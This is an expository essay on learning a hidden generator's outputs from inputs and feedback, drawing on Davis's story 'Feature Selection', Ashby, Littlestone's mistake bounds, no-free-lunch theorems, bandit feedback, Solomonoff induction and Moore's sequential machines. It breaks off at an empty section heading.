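# Predicting a Black Box: Learning a Hidden Generator's Outputs Without Knowing Its Mechanism

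## A hidden generator, a learner and a verdict of right or wrong

A black box is a system that an observer can study only through its inputs and outputs. A simple thought experiment uses one to test knowledge. A hidden procedure, the generator, takes an input and produces an output. A learner, which may be a person or a program, gets the same input and tries to give the same output. Someone then tells the learner whether the answer was right. The learner never sees the mechanism, meaning the parts and steps inside the generator that produce the output.

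The thought experiment has no standard form. It matters to epistemology, the study of knowledge, because it separates predicting what something will do from understanding how it works. These usually go together. A mechanic who knows how an engine works can normally predict what it will do, and a driver who can always predict what it will do has probably learned something about how it works. When the mechanism is hidden, we can ask how well a learner can predict the generator's outputs if it is told only whether each prediction is right or wrong, and whether a learner that never made a mistake would therefore understand the generator.

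### What can vary

The generator can be almost anything that turns inputs into outputs, such as a person with a rule in mind, an electrical circuit, a computer program or the solar system. It may be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input in the same circumstances. It may involve chance, in which case even a learner who knew everything about it would sometimes be wrong. Or it may follow no general rule. For example, it could be a lookup table, a stored list of inputs and their outputs, that somebody filled by rolling dice. A learner could then get an entry right only by luck or by having seen it before.

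Who picks the inputs also matters. A learner who chooses them can test whatever is still unclear, while one who doesn't may wait a long time for an informative input. The second learner also risks distribution shift, where the inputs become different in kind from those in training, and a rule that never failed in training may then fail immediately.

After each attempt, the learner receives either full feedback, which shows the correct answer, or verdict-only feedback, which shows only whether the attempt was right or wrong. Verdict-only feedback gives much less information when there are many possible answers.

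Learners also differ in what they know beforehand. A learner may know nothing about the generator, not even what sort of thing it is. Another may know the candidate family, which is the set of mechanisms the generator might have. The term for this set in learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, is "hypothesis class". Some learners know the mechanism but not its settings, like a codebreaker who has the enemy's cipher machine but not today's key. A learner who also knows the settings has nothing left to learn and only needs to calculate, though the calculation may take too long to finish.

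### Davis's "Feature Selection"

In Zack M. Davis's short story "Feature Selection", a learner wakes without memories and receives two streams of data. GreaterWrong (2021), a mirror of the forum LessWrong, dates the story to 1 November 2021. The first stream carries sequences of 671,187 whole numbers, each between 0 and 255. The second pairs each of these with a sequence of ten to fifteen numbers, such as 82, 69, 68, 32, 84, 82, 73, 65, 78, 71, 76, 69. After a while the second stream stops, and the learner feels an urge to produce something in its place. It tries a string of zeros, feels a stab of pain and receives the correct sequence. It offers that same sequence on the next turn and feels pain again.

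The short sequences so far have used numbers from 32 to 89, which leaves 58 possibilities for each place. There are 58¹⁰ + 58¹¹ + … + 58¹⁵ possible sequences of 10 to 15 numbers, or about 2.9 × 10²⁶, so a blind guess succeeds with a probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁷. Each bit of information can halve the number of possibilities, so the learner needs 87.9 bits, which only the long sequence can supply.

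That figure is correct for a learner who thinks every short sequence equally likely, but it greatly overstates the task. The story has only fifteen possible answers, so a learner who had the list would need log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits, to identify the right one. Each long sequence takes up about 5.4 million bits. The learner has far more data than the answer requires, and the hard part is finding the few bits that matter. In machine learning, picking out the properties of the data that bear on the answer is called "feature selection".

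Most of each long sequence is single digits that look random, with occasional bursts of larger numbers. The bursts have three patterns. Some are pairs of numbers near 240 with one small number between pairs, and some are pairs near 150 with the same spacing. The rest, about half of all cases, are single numbers near 200 with two small numbers between them. The learner writes a short program to measure the bursts. One sequence has 403 bursts, whose lengths rise from 2 through 4, 8 and 12 to 636 and then fall back to 2. In other sequences, every burst has the same length, such as 438.

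The learner makes a table of these features against the short sequences and quickly finds regularities. The number 32 splits every short sequence into two "words". The first word matches the pattern of the bursts. Pairs near 240 have their own word, pairs near 150 have another, and singles near 200 have one of three others. The second word matches the lengths. Constant lengths always go with the same word, and lengths that rise and fall go with one of two others.

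This is the learner's first theory. If the five first words are equally common, the learner gets the first word right with probability 2/5 + (3/5 × 1/3) = 3/5 and the second with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3, so the whole answer is right two times in five. The next sequence is unambiguous, with pairs near 150 in bursts of constant length 322, and the learner gets its first reward.

The learner works out the remaining distinctions by measuring the sequences more closely. Among sequences whose burst lengths rise and fall, some change by a nearly constant amount from burst to burst, while others shoot up, level off and then plunge. This difference determines the second word. To tell apart the three first words that share a pattern, the learner tries dividing the position at which the first burst begins by three. The notes cover nine such sequences, three for each word. The three with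 one word start at positions 136,620, 214,824 and 224,652, which all leave remainder 0. The starting positions all leave remainder 1 for another word and remainder 2 for the last. If position had nothing to do with the words, the chance of such a clean split would be 6 in 19,683. From then on the learner makes no mistakes.

| What the learner can tell apart | First word right | Second word right | Whole answer right |
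|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (blind guess) | – | – | 3.5 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| Burst patterns; constant or changing lengths | 3/5 | 2/3 | 40% |
| Also steady or uneven change in length | 3/5 | 1 | 60% |
| Also the remainder of the starting position | 1 | 1 | 100% |

### What an insider sees

To someone who knows where the numbers come from, the long sequences are pictures and the short ones are text. Each long sequence lists the pixels of a colour picture row by row, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The picture is 473 pixels wide and 473 high, so the sequence has 473 × 473 × 3 = 671,187 numbers. The short sequences are in ASCII, a standard code that gives each character a number. In this code, 66, 76, 85, 69 spells BLUE, 32 is a space, and the twelve numbers quoted earlier spell RED TRIANGLE. The task is to name the colour and shape of a figure on a dark background.

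The pixel colours explain every rule the learner found. On a screen, yellow is red plus green, so a yellow pixel gives two high numbers and one low one. Teal does the same with green and blue. Pure red, green and blue pixels each give one high number out of three, and its position depends on the colour. Counting from one, red values are at positions that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, green values at those that leave 2, and blue values at those that leave 0.

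A burst is one row of the figure. In the first sequence the learner examines, the first three bursts begin at positions 42,925, 44,344 and 45,763. They are 1,419 apart, which is three times 473, the length of a row. A square with sides parallel to the frame has rows of equal width, and a triangle widens or narrows at a steady rate. A circle of radius r has width 2√(r² − d²) at distance d from its centre, so its width changes fast near the top and bottom and hardly at all in the middle.

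An insider would start with a nearly perfect score, but might miss some answers because the picture format does not determine which words the labels use. Whoever labelled the figures could have written CYAN instead of TEAL, and only an example would show which word they chose. Knowing this generator's mechanism includes knowing how it names figures as well as how it draws them.

Davis's learner has help that a stricter version of the thought experiment would leave out. The learner sees labelled examples before having to answer, and gets full feedback, meaning the correct label after every mistake. If the only feedback were "right" or "wrong", each wrong guess would rule out just one of about 10²⁶ possible sequences. The learner also turns out to know English, a programming language and the common data formats, without remembering how they were learned.

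The order of events in the story matters for the philosophical question. The learner gets a perfect score first and is still puzzled. When the sequences are described as bursts, a figure that starts one position later is practically the same figure, yet the correct answer changes. Whatever produced the sequences must therefore divide them up in some other way. Chunks of three would explain the remainders, and they suggest colour values. Within moments the learner has decoded the labels, drawn the pictures and concluded that the generator is a program for classifying images.

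Davis's subject in this story was how concepts work, though many readers took it to be about AI. In a later review of the story, he wrote that to him it was not about AI, and that he had added the last two paragraphs, in which the program thinks of escape, because he needed something that felt like an ending. He had first imagined a person waking up in a room, but switched to a program because he could think of no plausible reason for a person to have to decode raw pixel values.

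The idea came out of a forum exchange with the researcher John Wentworth. Davis had offered ten pairs of numbers, drawn from two bell curves, and said he could see how an observer might summarize them by an average and a spread, but he asked how the observer had come to see pairs in the first place. Wentworth answered, roughly, that one looks for summaries that leave the remaining details independent, so that someone who has the summary learns nothing more about one part of the data from another part. A third participant doubted that this was a full explanation and suspected that people come equipped with many rules about which features to look for. If so, every human learner has some candidate family in place before the first input arrives.

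### Behavioural and mechanistic understanding

After reaching a perfect score but before discovering the pictures, Davis's learner has behavioural understanding of the generator, meaning it can predict the generator's output for a given input. It does not yet have mechanistic understanding, which is knowing how the generator produces its outputs, including what would happen if a part were changed.

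Philosophers of science have tried to define what a mechanism is. The survey of definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* begins with Stuart Glennan, who in 1996 described a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through the interaction of its parts according to direct causal laws. *Thinking about mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) instead defines mechanisms as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes, with examples from neurobiology and molecular biology. The two accounts differ over whether a mechanism needs laws, but in both the output depends on what the parts do and how they fit together, so changing a part is a good way to test whether someone knows the mechanism.

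Suppose the builder of Davis's generator changed one step, so that it stored each pixel's blue value first and its red value last. The learner with the perfect score would still name yellow, teal and green figures correctly, but it would call every red figure blue and every blue figure red, and its score would fall to 60%. Someone with mechanistic understanding who was told of the change could predict which answers would be wrong and how to correct them.

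The learner's rules can also fail when the generator hasn't changed. Every square in the story has sides parallel to the frame. If a square stood on its corner, its rows would widen and then narrow at a steady rate, so the learner would call it a triangle. This is distribution shift, because the inputs have changed but the generator still labels squares as squares.

Learners can work in different ways, and their answers may not reveal which. One learner might keep a lookup table of past cases, which would be no use in Davis's story because the noise differs from one picture to the next. Another might use rules about bursts. A third might derive its predictions from a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of the thing it is predicting. Davis's learner has something like this once it turns the numbers into a picture and looks at the shape.

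### The closed watch and the black box

Einstein and Infeld described a well-known precursor to this thought experiment in *The Evolution of Physics* (1938). They compared people who try to understand reality to a man with a watch he cannot open. He sees the face and the moving hands and hears the ticking. If he is ingenious, he may picture a mechanism that would explain everything he observes, but he can never be sure it is the only one that would. He cannot compare his picture with the real mechanism, or even imagine what such a comparison would mean. He can only expect the picture to become simpler and explain more as his knowledge increases.

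Einstein and Infeld were writing about physical concepts in general, which they considered free creations of the human mind. They thought it meaningless to compare a picture of the mechanism with the mechanism itself, but the comparison makes sense for a generator that somebody built, because the builder can look inside. Artificial cases are therefore useful for checking the learner's picture of the mechanism as well as its answers.

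The general theory of the sealed box came from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a 1956 textbook, he traced the problem to electrical engineering, where an engineer is given a sealed box with terminals and must work out what he can about its contents by applying any voltage he likes to the inputs and watching the outputs. In one of Ashby's examples, someone had to decide, without opening a faulty secret bomb-sight, whether to send it for repair or scrap it. He saw the same problem when a doctor tests a patient with brain damage and when a child learns to work a door handle without seeing the latch.

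Ashby's experimenter first decides what will count as input and output, then records both at each step in what Ashby calls the protocol. An experimenter who knows nothing about the box may as well choose inputs by throwing dice, since there is no reason yet to prefer one test over another. The experimenter then turns the protocol into a table of what followed each state under each input. If the same state and input always lead to the same result, the box is determinate and the table can be used to predict it. If they sometimes lead to different results, the experimenter can take more variables into account, as a chemist might find that an erratic system becomes regular once traces of chloride are considered. If that fails, the experimenter can settle for predicting averages. Ashby's central claim was that everything one can learn from the box is a re-coding of the protocol.

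One of his exercises shows how useful a small candidate family is. Two identical-looking boxes have lost their labels. Each has an input a and an output x. At every step, one box turns x into x + 1 − a, and the other turns x into (1 + a)x − 2 + a. When a is zero, the first box's output goes up by one and the second's goes down by two, so a single trial is enough to identify the box and predict all its future outputs.

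By Ashby's standard, the bursts and the pixels in Davis's story are two re-codings of one protocol. They predict equally well on the pictures the learner has seen, so the case for the pixels must rest on other grounds. The pixels make an odd rule about remainders unsurprising, which is the kind of simplification Einstein and Infeld hoped for, and they fit data formats the learner already knew. These are good reasons but not proof, because two generators with different mechanisms can be observationally equivalent, meaning no test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart.

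This did not trouble Ashby much. He thought that science is not immediately concerned with what a system "really" is, and that partial knowledge can be complete within its scope. For example, someone who knows only how odd and even numbers multiply can tell whether any product is odd or even without calculating it. Philosophers who think that explaining something means finding its mechanism would reply that this person still has more to learn about multiplication.

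Whether they are right may depend on the generator, and three questions help to settle each case. Can the learner predict the outputs, and after how many trials? Does knowing the mechanism help, and if so, does it only save time or does it make prediction possible at all? What would a learner who predicted perfectly still lack? The answer to one question need not determine the others. For example, most people can describe how a coin toss works, but this doesn't help them predict the next one.

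## A box with ten switches

A box has ten switches and a lamp. Each switch is up or down, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings, and the setting alone determines whether the lamp is on or off. On each trial, somebody sets the switches, and the learner predicts whether the lamp will be on and then hears whether the prediction was right.

If we count two boxes as the same when they behave the same, a box is a choice of on or off for each of the 1,024 settings. That makes 2¹⁰²⁴ possible boxes, a number with 309 digits. A learner with no idea of the mechanism has to allow for all of them. Seeing the lamp on at one setting rules out half the boxes, but at any other setting exactly half of the remaining boxes still have the lamp on. One setting is therefore no evidence about the next, and the learner can only fill in a lookup table. If somebody picked the box at random, the learner will guess wrong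 on about 512 settings the first time it sees them, usually between 480 and 544. Once the table is full, the learner makes no more mistakes.

### What a hint is worth

Now suppose we tell the learner that the lamp is on when an odd number of switches in some secret subset are up. A staircase light with a switch on every floor works this way, since flipping any switch changes it. The learner still doesn't know the wiring, which could take many forms, but only 1,024 of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules remain, because each of the ten switches is either in the subset or not.

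Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, counted the mistakes of a learner in this position. He described the halving algorithm, versions of which go back to at least 1972. The learner keeps a list of all candidates that fit the results so far. At each new setting, it predicts the output that most candidates on the list predict, choosing either output if there is a tie. Once it sees the result, it crosses off the candidates that were wrong.

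This learner makes at most ten mistakes. Whenever it is wrong, at least half of the listed candidates were wrong too, and it crosses them off. The list shrinks from 1,024 to at most 512 after one mistake, 256 after two and 1 after ten. The true candidate never leaves the list, so by then it is the only one left, and there can't be an eleventh mistake. In general, a learner of this kind with N candidates, one of them true, makes at most log₂ N mistakes. Without the hint, the bound is log₂ 2¹⁰²⁴ = 1,024 mistakes, which is useless because there are only 1,024 settings.

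Suppose the secret subset is switches 2, 5 and 7. On the first trial, switches 2 and 3 are up. The lamp would be on for half the candidate subsets, so the learner has to guess. The lamp is on, which leaves 512 candidates. On the second trial, switches 3 and 5 are up. The candidates split evenly again, and the lamp is on, which leaves 256. On the third trial, switches 2 and 5 are up, and the learner can predict the result with certainty. Exactly one of switches 2 and 3 is in the subset, and so is exactly one of 3 and 5, so 2 and 5 must be both in or both out, and the lamp will be off in either case.

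In every trial with this family, either the earlier results settle the answer or the remaining candidates split evenly. Ten even splits identify the subset, so a learner who guesses by tossing a coin will make five mistakes on average. A learner who follows a fixed rule cannot guarantee fewer than ten. This follows from a general result cited in *A note on the price of bandit feedback for mistake-bounded online learning* (Geneson, 2021).

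A learner that may choose the settings can identify the subset in ten tests, without guessing. In each test it puts one switch up and leaves the others down, and the lamp comes on only if that switch is in the subset. Nine tests are never enough, because ten switches have 1,024 possible subsets and nine on-or-off results have only 512 combinations.

However, a learner can make few mistakes without knowing the rule. One of Littlestone's examples works like a combination lock. The lamp is on at one secret setting and off at all others, which again gives 1,024 candidates. A learner who always predicts "off" is right every time until the lamp comes on, even though it doesn't yet know the combination. Its only mistake then reveals the combination. A learner who searches for the combination may have to try 1,023 settings before it is sure.

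Littlestone also worked out exactly how many mistakes an opponent can be sure of forcing. The opponent chooses settings on which the remaining candidates disagree and declares each prediction wrong, for as long as some candidate still fits. The number of mistakes guaranteed this way, now called the family's Littlestone dimension, is 10 for the odd-number boxes, 1 for the combination locks and 1,024 for all boxes together.

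These bounds hold for any sequence of settings, so distribution shift doesn't invalidate them. But they don't limit when the mistakes happen. The learner could see the same setting a thousand times before it sees settings whose outputs it can't yet predict.

The bounds also depend on the hint being true. If the box is one of the random ones, a learner who trusts the hint will soon have only one candidate left, and each new setting will then have an even chance of contradicting it. The learner will probably find out quickly that the hint was false, but it will then have no candidates and will have to go back to filling in a table.

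With thirty switches, the hint matters far more. There are 1,073,741,824 settings, and trying them all at one per second would take 34 years. A learner without the hint would guess wrong on about 537 million of them the first time it saw each one. With the hint, it makes at most 30 mistakes, or needs 30 tests if it can choose which settings to test.

None of this counts the computation the learner must do. The halving algorithm would start with a list of more than a billion candidates, though for this family the learner can avoid the list by treating each result as an equation and solving the equations together. Some other small families seem to have no such shortcut, and pseudorandom number generators rely on its absence.

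### Learning from random examples

In many real cases the learner first studies some examples and then has to answer without further correction. Suppose somebody draws settings at random and shows the learner each one with the state of the lamp. The learner then adopts any candidate that fits all the examples. It might get unlucky examples, so we can ask only that it probably ends up with a rule that is nearly right.

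Call a candidate bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of settings. A bad candidate fits one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and fits m of them with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). If the family H has |H| members, the chance that any bad candidate fits all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough that

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

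In words, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but halving the permitted error doubles it.

Suppose we want at most 5% error with 99% confidence, so ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. For the 1,024 odd-number boxes, the formula gives 20 × (6.93 + 4.61), or 231 examples. For all boxes, it gives 20 × (709.78 + 4.61), or 14,288 examples, about fourteen times the number of settings.

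| | Ten switches | Thirty switches |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | 1,024 | 1,073,741,824 |
| First-sight errors without the hint (average) | 512 | 536,870,912 |
| Mistakes with the hint (at most) | 10 | 30 |
| Chosen tests with the hint | 10 | 30 |
| Random examples with the hint (sample bound) | 231 | 508 |
| Random examples without the hint (sample bound) | 14,288 | 14.9 billion |

Both sample bounds are larger than necessary here, because they have to cover any family of rules of the same size. Two different odd-number rules disagree on exactly half of the settings, so each random example has an even chance of ruling out a wrong one. After 17 examples, the chance that any wrong rule still fits them all is below 1%. Without the hint, a learner who fills in a table would need about 2,400 random examples to bring its average error down to 5%. By then it would have seen nine tenths of the settings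 and would be guessing on the rest.

Both bounds assume that the true box is in the family. The sample bound also assumes that the later settings are drawn in the same way as the examples. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes guarantees of this kind as relative to a model. Such guarantees show that a method works well given the family it uses, but they can't show that the family was a good choice.

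### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems bear on whether a clever enough learner could do without a family and get everything from the data. These results date from the 1990s and are due mainly to the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. These three features make eight kinds of bowl, just as three switches make eight settings. Suppose we have tasted six kinds and want to predict whether the other two are tasty. Each could be tasty or not, so there are four possibilities. Whatever we predict, we will be right about both kinds in one case, right about only one in two cases, and wrong about both in one case.

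The same argument applies to the lamp. If the learner has seen 1,000 of the 1,024 settings, there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways to fill in the other 24. Any set of predictions is completely right for one of these and completely wrong for another, and on average it gets 12 settings wrong. The exact theorem is that if we give every possible box equal weight, every learner has an average error of one half on the settings it hasn't seen. A learner who follows the odd-number rule therefore does no better on those settings, on average, than one who always predicts the opposite.

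Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this conclusion depends on weighting all boxes equally. Treating all boxes as equally likely means assuming that seen settings are no guide to unseen ones, in which case nobody can learn. They think Wolpert needed to justify this assumption and didn't. The equal weights are wrong if somebody has wired the box by a rule.

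They accept a weaker claim, which needs no weights. For any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. Averaged over all boxes, a learner that has seen at most 512 of the 1,024 settings is wrong on half of the unseen ones, which is at least a quarter of all settings. So there must be some box on which it does at least that badly. Yet a learner that assumed exactly that box from the start would make no mistakes on it.

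Sterkenburg and Grünwald also argue that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a family of candidates, rather than data alone. The halving algorithm, for example, can use any finite family, and its bound holds for whichever one we give it. The theorems don't contradict that bound, but they do rule out a method that would succeed on every box without being given a family.

### When the learner hears only "right" or "wrong"

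So far the kind of feedback hasn't mattered, because the lamp has only two states. A learner who is told that "on" was wrong knows that the answer was "off". With more possible answers, being told only whether a guess was right (often called "bandit feedback" in learning theory) can be much worse than being told the answer.

Suppose the lamp is replaced with a display that can show 1,000 symbols, and the box always shows the same one. With full feedback, the learner makes at most one mistake, because it then sees the symbol. With verdict-only feedback, it has to try the symbols one by one and may make 999 mistakes before only one symbol is left. If the symbol was chosen at random, it will make 499.5 mistakes on average. Geneson notes that if a learner can guarantee at most one mistake with full feedback, and there are k possible answers, a good learner with verdict-only feedback makes at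 most k − 1 mistakes.

We can adapt the halving algorithm to verdicts. If there are k possible answers and the learner gives the most common prediction among its remaining candidates, at least one in k of them agrees with it. A verdict of "wrong" therefore removes at least that share of the candidates, and a learner who starts with N candidates makes at most about k ln N mistakes. This is still far fewer than a lookup table makes when the family is small and the inputs are many, but the bound now grows in proportion to k.

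Auer and Long (1999), in *Structural Results About On-Line Learning Models with and Without Queries*, found that learning with weaker feedback is often not much harder than learning with stronger feedback. Their results imply that verdict-only feedback multiplies the number of mistakes by at most a constant times k log k. Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, explicitly bounded the number of mistakes at 4k ln k times the Littlestone dimension. They also showed that verdict-only feedback can multiply the number of mistakes by at least (k − 1)/2 when every table of inputs and answers is possible, because the learner then has to search for the right answer separately at each input.

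Whether the logarithm is needed depends on the learner. A box with ten dials instead of ten switches illustrates this. Each dial has p positions, numbered from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime number, and a secret multiplier in the same range. The box multiplies each dial's position by its multiplier, adds up the results, divides by p and displays the remainder. With p = 2, this is the odd-number box again. With full feedback, a learner can predict this box with at most ten mistakes, however many positions the dials have. With 101 positions and verdict-only feedback, k ln N is about 4,660.

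Philip Long argued in 2020 that when there are many positions, no learner that follows a fixed rule can do much better than this formula. Geneson found that one step in the proof fails when one candidate's list of secret multipliers is a multiple of another's, and repaired it. Learners that sometimes guess at random can do better. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024) proved in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* that the expected number of mistakes for these learners rises by a factor of at most about k, without the logarithm, and that for some families it does rise that much.

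Learning from only "right" or "wrong" similarly takes more trials when inputs arrive at random. If the learner guesses at random among the k answers, one guess in k is right and gives it a labelled example, so it needs about k times as many trials as with full feedback. Hanneke, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback*, describe a better method, in which the learner learns to narrow the answers to a list half as long, guesses only within that list, then halves it again, and so on. They proved that the number of trials needed depends, apart from logarithmic factors, on how many alternatives the family leaves open, added up over the inputs. The number of symbols on the display matters less. If the learner knows that each setting shows one of two particular symbols, it can again infer the answer from "wrong", even if the display could show a thousand.

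Their example of why this matters is a new virus, where each patient responds to exactly one of several drugs. A doctor who tries one drug finds out whether it worked, but if it failed, the doctor doesn't find out which other drug would have worked.

### Can a preference for simplicity replace the hint?

Scientists rarely get a hint about which family to use, but they manage anyway, perhaps because they prefer simple rules. "On when an odd number of switches 2, 5 and 7 are up" is a short description, while most boxes have no description much shorter than their full table of 1,024 bits. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ descriptions shorter than 1,014 bits, so fewer than one box in a thousand has a description that short. A learner who tried simple rules first might find the odd-number rule without a hint.

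In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a general method of prediction. The candidates are all the computer programs that produce a sequence of zeros and ones. A program L bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. To predict the next symbol, the learner keeps the programs that have reproduced the sequence so far and compares the total weight of those that continue with 0 to the total weight of those that continue with 1. To apply this to the box, we can go through the settings in a fixed order and write 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off.

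Supporters make large claims for this method. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* credits it with solving the old problem of how to choose probabilities before seeing any data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the computable processes include essentially any natural environment we can conceive of, so considering only those processes leaves out nothing that matters.

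*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) derives a strong guarantee for the method in two lines. The learner receives a penalty of −log₂ p whenever an event occurs that it had given probability p, so an event given probability one half adds a penalty of one bit. The probability that the learner gives to a whole sequence is a weighted sum of the probabilities given by all the candidates, so it is at least w times the probability given by any one candidate of weight w. The learner's total penalty therefore exceeds that candidate's by at most −log₂ w bits, however long the sequence gets.

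If we give each of the 1,024 odd-number rules a weight of 1/1,024, the limit is 10 bits. Each wrong prediction uses up at least one bit, so the learner again makes at most ten mistakes. With Solomonoff's weights, the limit is the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence. If that program is 300 bits long, the learner makes at most 300 mistakes. For ten switches, this isn't much better than the 512 first-sight errors of a learner with a table. For thirty switches, even a 400-bit program would mean at most 400 mistakes instead of 537 million. So a preference for simplicity could prevent nearly as many mistakes as the hint does, provided that the rule is short and there are many settings.

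But a rule's length depends on the programming language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers a sequence that has been all zeros so far. In an ordinary language, the shortest program that fits keeps printing zeros. In a language with different basic operations, a program that prints ten zeros and then ones may be shorter, and a learner using that language might expect a one next. Defenders reply that learners using different languages converge in their predictions as the data grow. That is true of the ideal method, but it doesn't help anyone predict the eleventh symbol.

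A worse problem is that no computer can carry out the method. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the underlying argument in 1963, in a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's theory of induction. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can write a program that works out at each step what the predictor expects and outputs the opposite. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor is wrong about every symbol. A builder who had the learner's program could make a ten-switch box this way, and the learner would be wrong the first time it saw each of the 1,024 settings. After that its table would be complete, but it would never stop being wrong about an endless sequence built the same way.

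Solomonoff's method escapes this argument only because it isn't computable. The learner would have to know which programs will eventually produce the observed sequence, and some programs run for ever without producing anything more. A computer can calculate a series of estimates that approach the right prediction, but as Sterkenburg explains, the learner can't tell how close they are, and a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. A learner that stops and uses the current estimate is following a computable method, so it loses the guarantee for all computable sequences. Neth adds that such approximations need not come to agree with one another, so the defence of the choice of language fails for any version that someone could use.

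Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains the guarantee. The proof only needs every candidate to have some positive weight, so weights unrelated to length would also work. Simplicity affects how soon the learner succeeds, because the learner may make many mistakes first if the right candidate has a small weight. Choosing the weights therefore favors some boxes over others, much as choosing a family does.

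For any fixed n, a computable learner can learn every sequence that some program of up to n bits can produce. Legg proved this in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, and also proved that such a learner's own program must be at least about n bits long. As in Putnam's argument, a program that runs the learner and outputs the opposite of each prediction produces a sequence the learner can't learn, and this program is only slightly longer than the learner. If the learner were much shorter than n bits, the program would also be under n bits, and its sequence would be one the learner has to learn. A learner for very complex generators must therefore be complex before it receives any data, even if its time and data are unlimited.

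## A sealed machine tested from outside

The box with ten switches had no memory. Its lamp depended only on the present setting, so a learner who had seen all 1,024 settings could predict the lamp at any setting. The outputs of many other generators also depend on past inputs. A ticket machine that has taken two coins responds to the next coin differently from one that has taken none, although the two may look the same from outside.

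The American mathematician Edward Moore used thought experiments to study generators of this kind in "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956). Moore's machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. Its current state and the input it receives determine its next state, which then determines the output. The experimenter may choose any inputs and record the outputs, but may not open the machine to see its parts and how they connect.

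One of Moore's examples is a secret device stolen from an enemy in wartime. The experimenter may know that it is a bomb fuse or a cipher machine, but has to find out exactly what it does. The device may also explode. Moore pointed out that the theory already covers this, because an exploded device is in a state that no input can get it out of. An experimenter whose inputs set it off can learn nothing more from that copy. Moore also mentioned a psychiatrist, who mostly talks to a patient and listens to the replies, and suggested that the ban on opening the machine is roughly what separates the psychiatrist from the brain surgeon.

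### A machine that hides its past

Moore first considered an experimenter who has the complete plan of a machine and wants to know only which state it started in. His Machine A has four states and two inputs, which we can think of as buttons marked 0 and 1. Its lamp is on only in state 4.

| State | Lamp | Next state after button 0 | Next state after button 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 4 | 3 |
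| 2 | off | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | off | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | on | 2 | 2 |

Any two states of this machine behave differently under some test. State 4 is identifiable without pressing a button, because it is the only state with the lamp on. Button 0 separates state 1 from state 2, since it turns the lamp on from state 1 but not from state 2. Button 1 separates state 1 from state 3 in the same way, and either button separates state 2 from state 3.

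Suppose, however, that there is only one copy of the machine and it starts in state 1. If the experimenter presses 0, the lamp comes on and the machine moves to state 4. The same would have happened from state 3, so no later test can show which of the two it started in. If the experimenter presses 1 instead, the lamp stays off and the machine moves to state 3, as it would have from state 2. Either press therefore leaves two possible starting states that only the other button could have told apart. This is Moore's first theorem, that in some machines every pair of states can be told apart, but no single run is sure to reveal the starting state.

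Moore compared this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which measuring a particle's position more precisely makes its momentum less certain. With the machine, however, an experimenter can easily get around the limit by opening it and reading off the state, or by taking two copies in the same state and pressing 0 on one and 1 on the other.

The theorem also matters less for prediction than it seems to. After one press of either button, the experimenter always knows Machine A's current state. For example, if the lamp was off and the experimenter pressed button 0, the machine is now in state 4 if the lamp turned on and in state 1 if it stayed off. From then on, the experimenter can predict every output without ever finding out which state the machine started in.

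### No test is long enough

An experimenter without the plan is worse off. Moore's second theorem is that for any machine and any test of it, some other machine would have given exactly the same results, though a further test could tell the two apart.

The proof shows how to build the other machine. Suppose someone has pressed the buttons of Machine A a million times and recorded whether the lamp was on after each press. We make a million and one copies of Machine A's four states and connect them in series, so that each press moves the new machine to the state Machine A would enter, but in the next copy. After the last copy we add a state in which the lamp stays on forever. The new machine has about four million states. It does exactly what Machine A does for a million presses and differs soon afterwards. A longer test would reveal the difference, but the same method would then produce a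 machine that passes the longer test too.

So no finite series of tests can identify a completely unknown machine. Some test separates the two machines, so they are not observationally equivalent, but the experimenter can't be sure that the tests so far have included it.

Knowing the number of states changes this. If a machine has two buttons, a lamp and at most four states, its plan has eight arrows, each leading to one of four states, and shows whether the lamp is on or off in each state. If we call the starting state 1, there are 4⁸ × 2⁴ = 1,048,576 such plans. If we apply the halving algorithm from the last section to these plans, it makes at most 20 mistakes in predicting the lamp, whatever buttons anyone presses. For a machine with a hundred states, the limit is 1,428 mistakes.

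Short tests are also enough to tell small machines apart. Take two four-state machines, each in a particular state. If their behaviour ever differs, some sequence of at most six presses will show it. The machines have eight states between them, and if there is any difference to find, sorting these states by whether the lamp is on gives at least two groups. Each extra press allowed in the tests must then split at least one group, or longer tests will never split any. Eight states can form at most eight groups, so at most six more splits are possible.

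Moore proved that if every state of a machine can be reached from every other, and the number of states has a known limit, an experimenter can identify the machine in a finite time. A real machine may have two states that behave identically, and an experimenter working from outside cannot tell them apart. However, Moore showed that all machines of this kind with the same behaviour share one smallest design, apart from the names of the states. The experimenter can hope to find that design, though the builder may have used a larger one.

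### The combination lock

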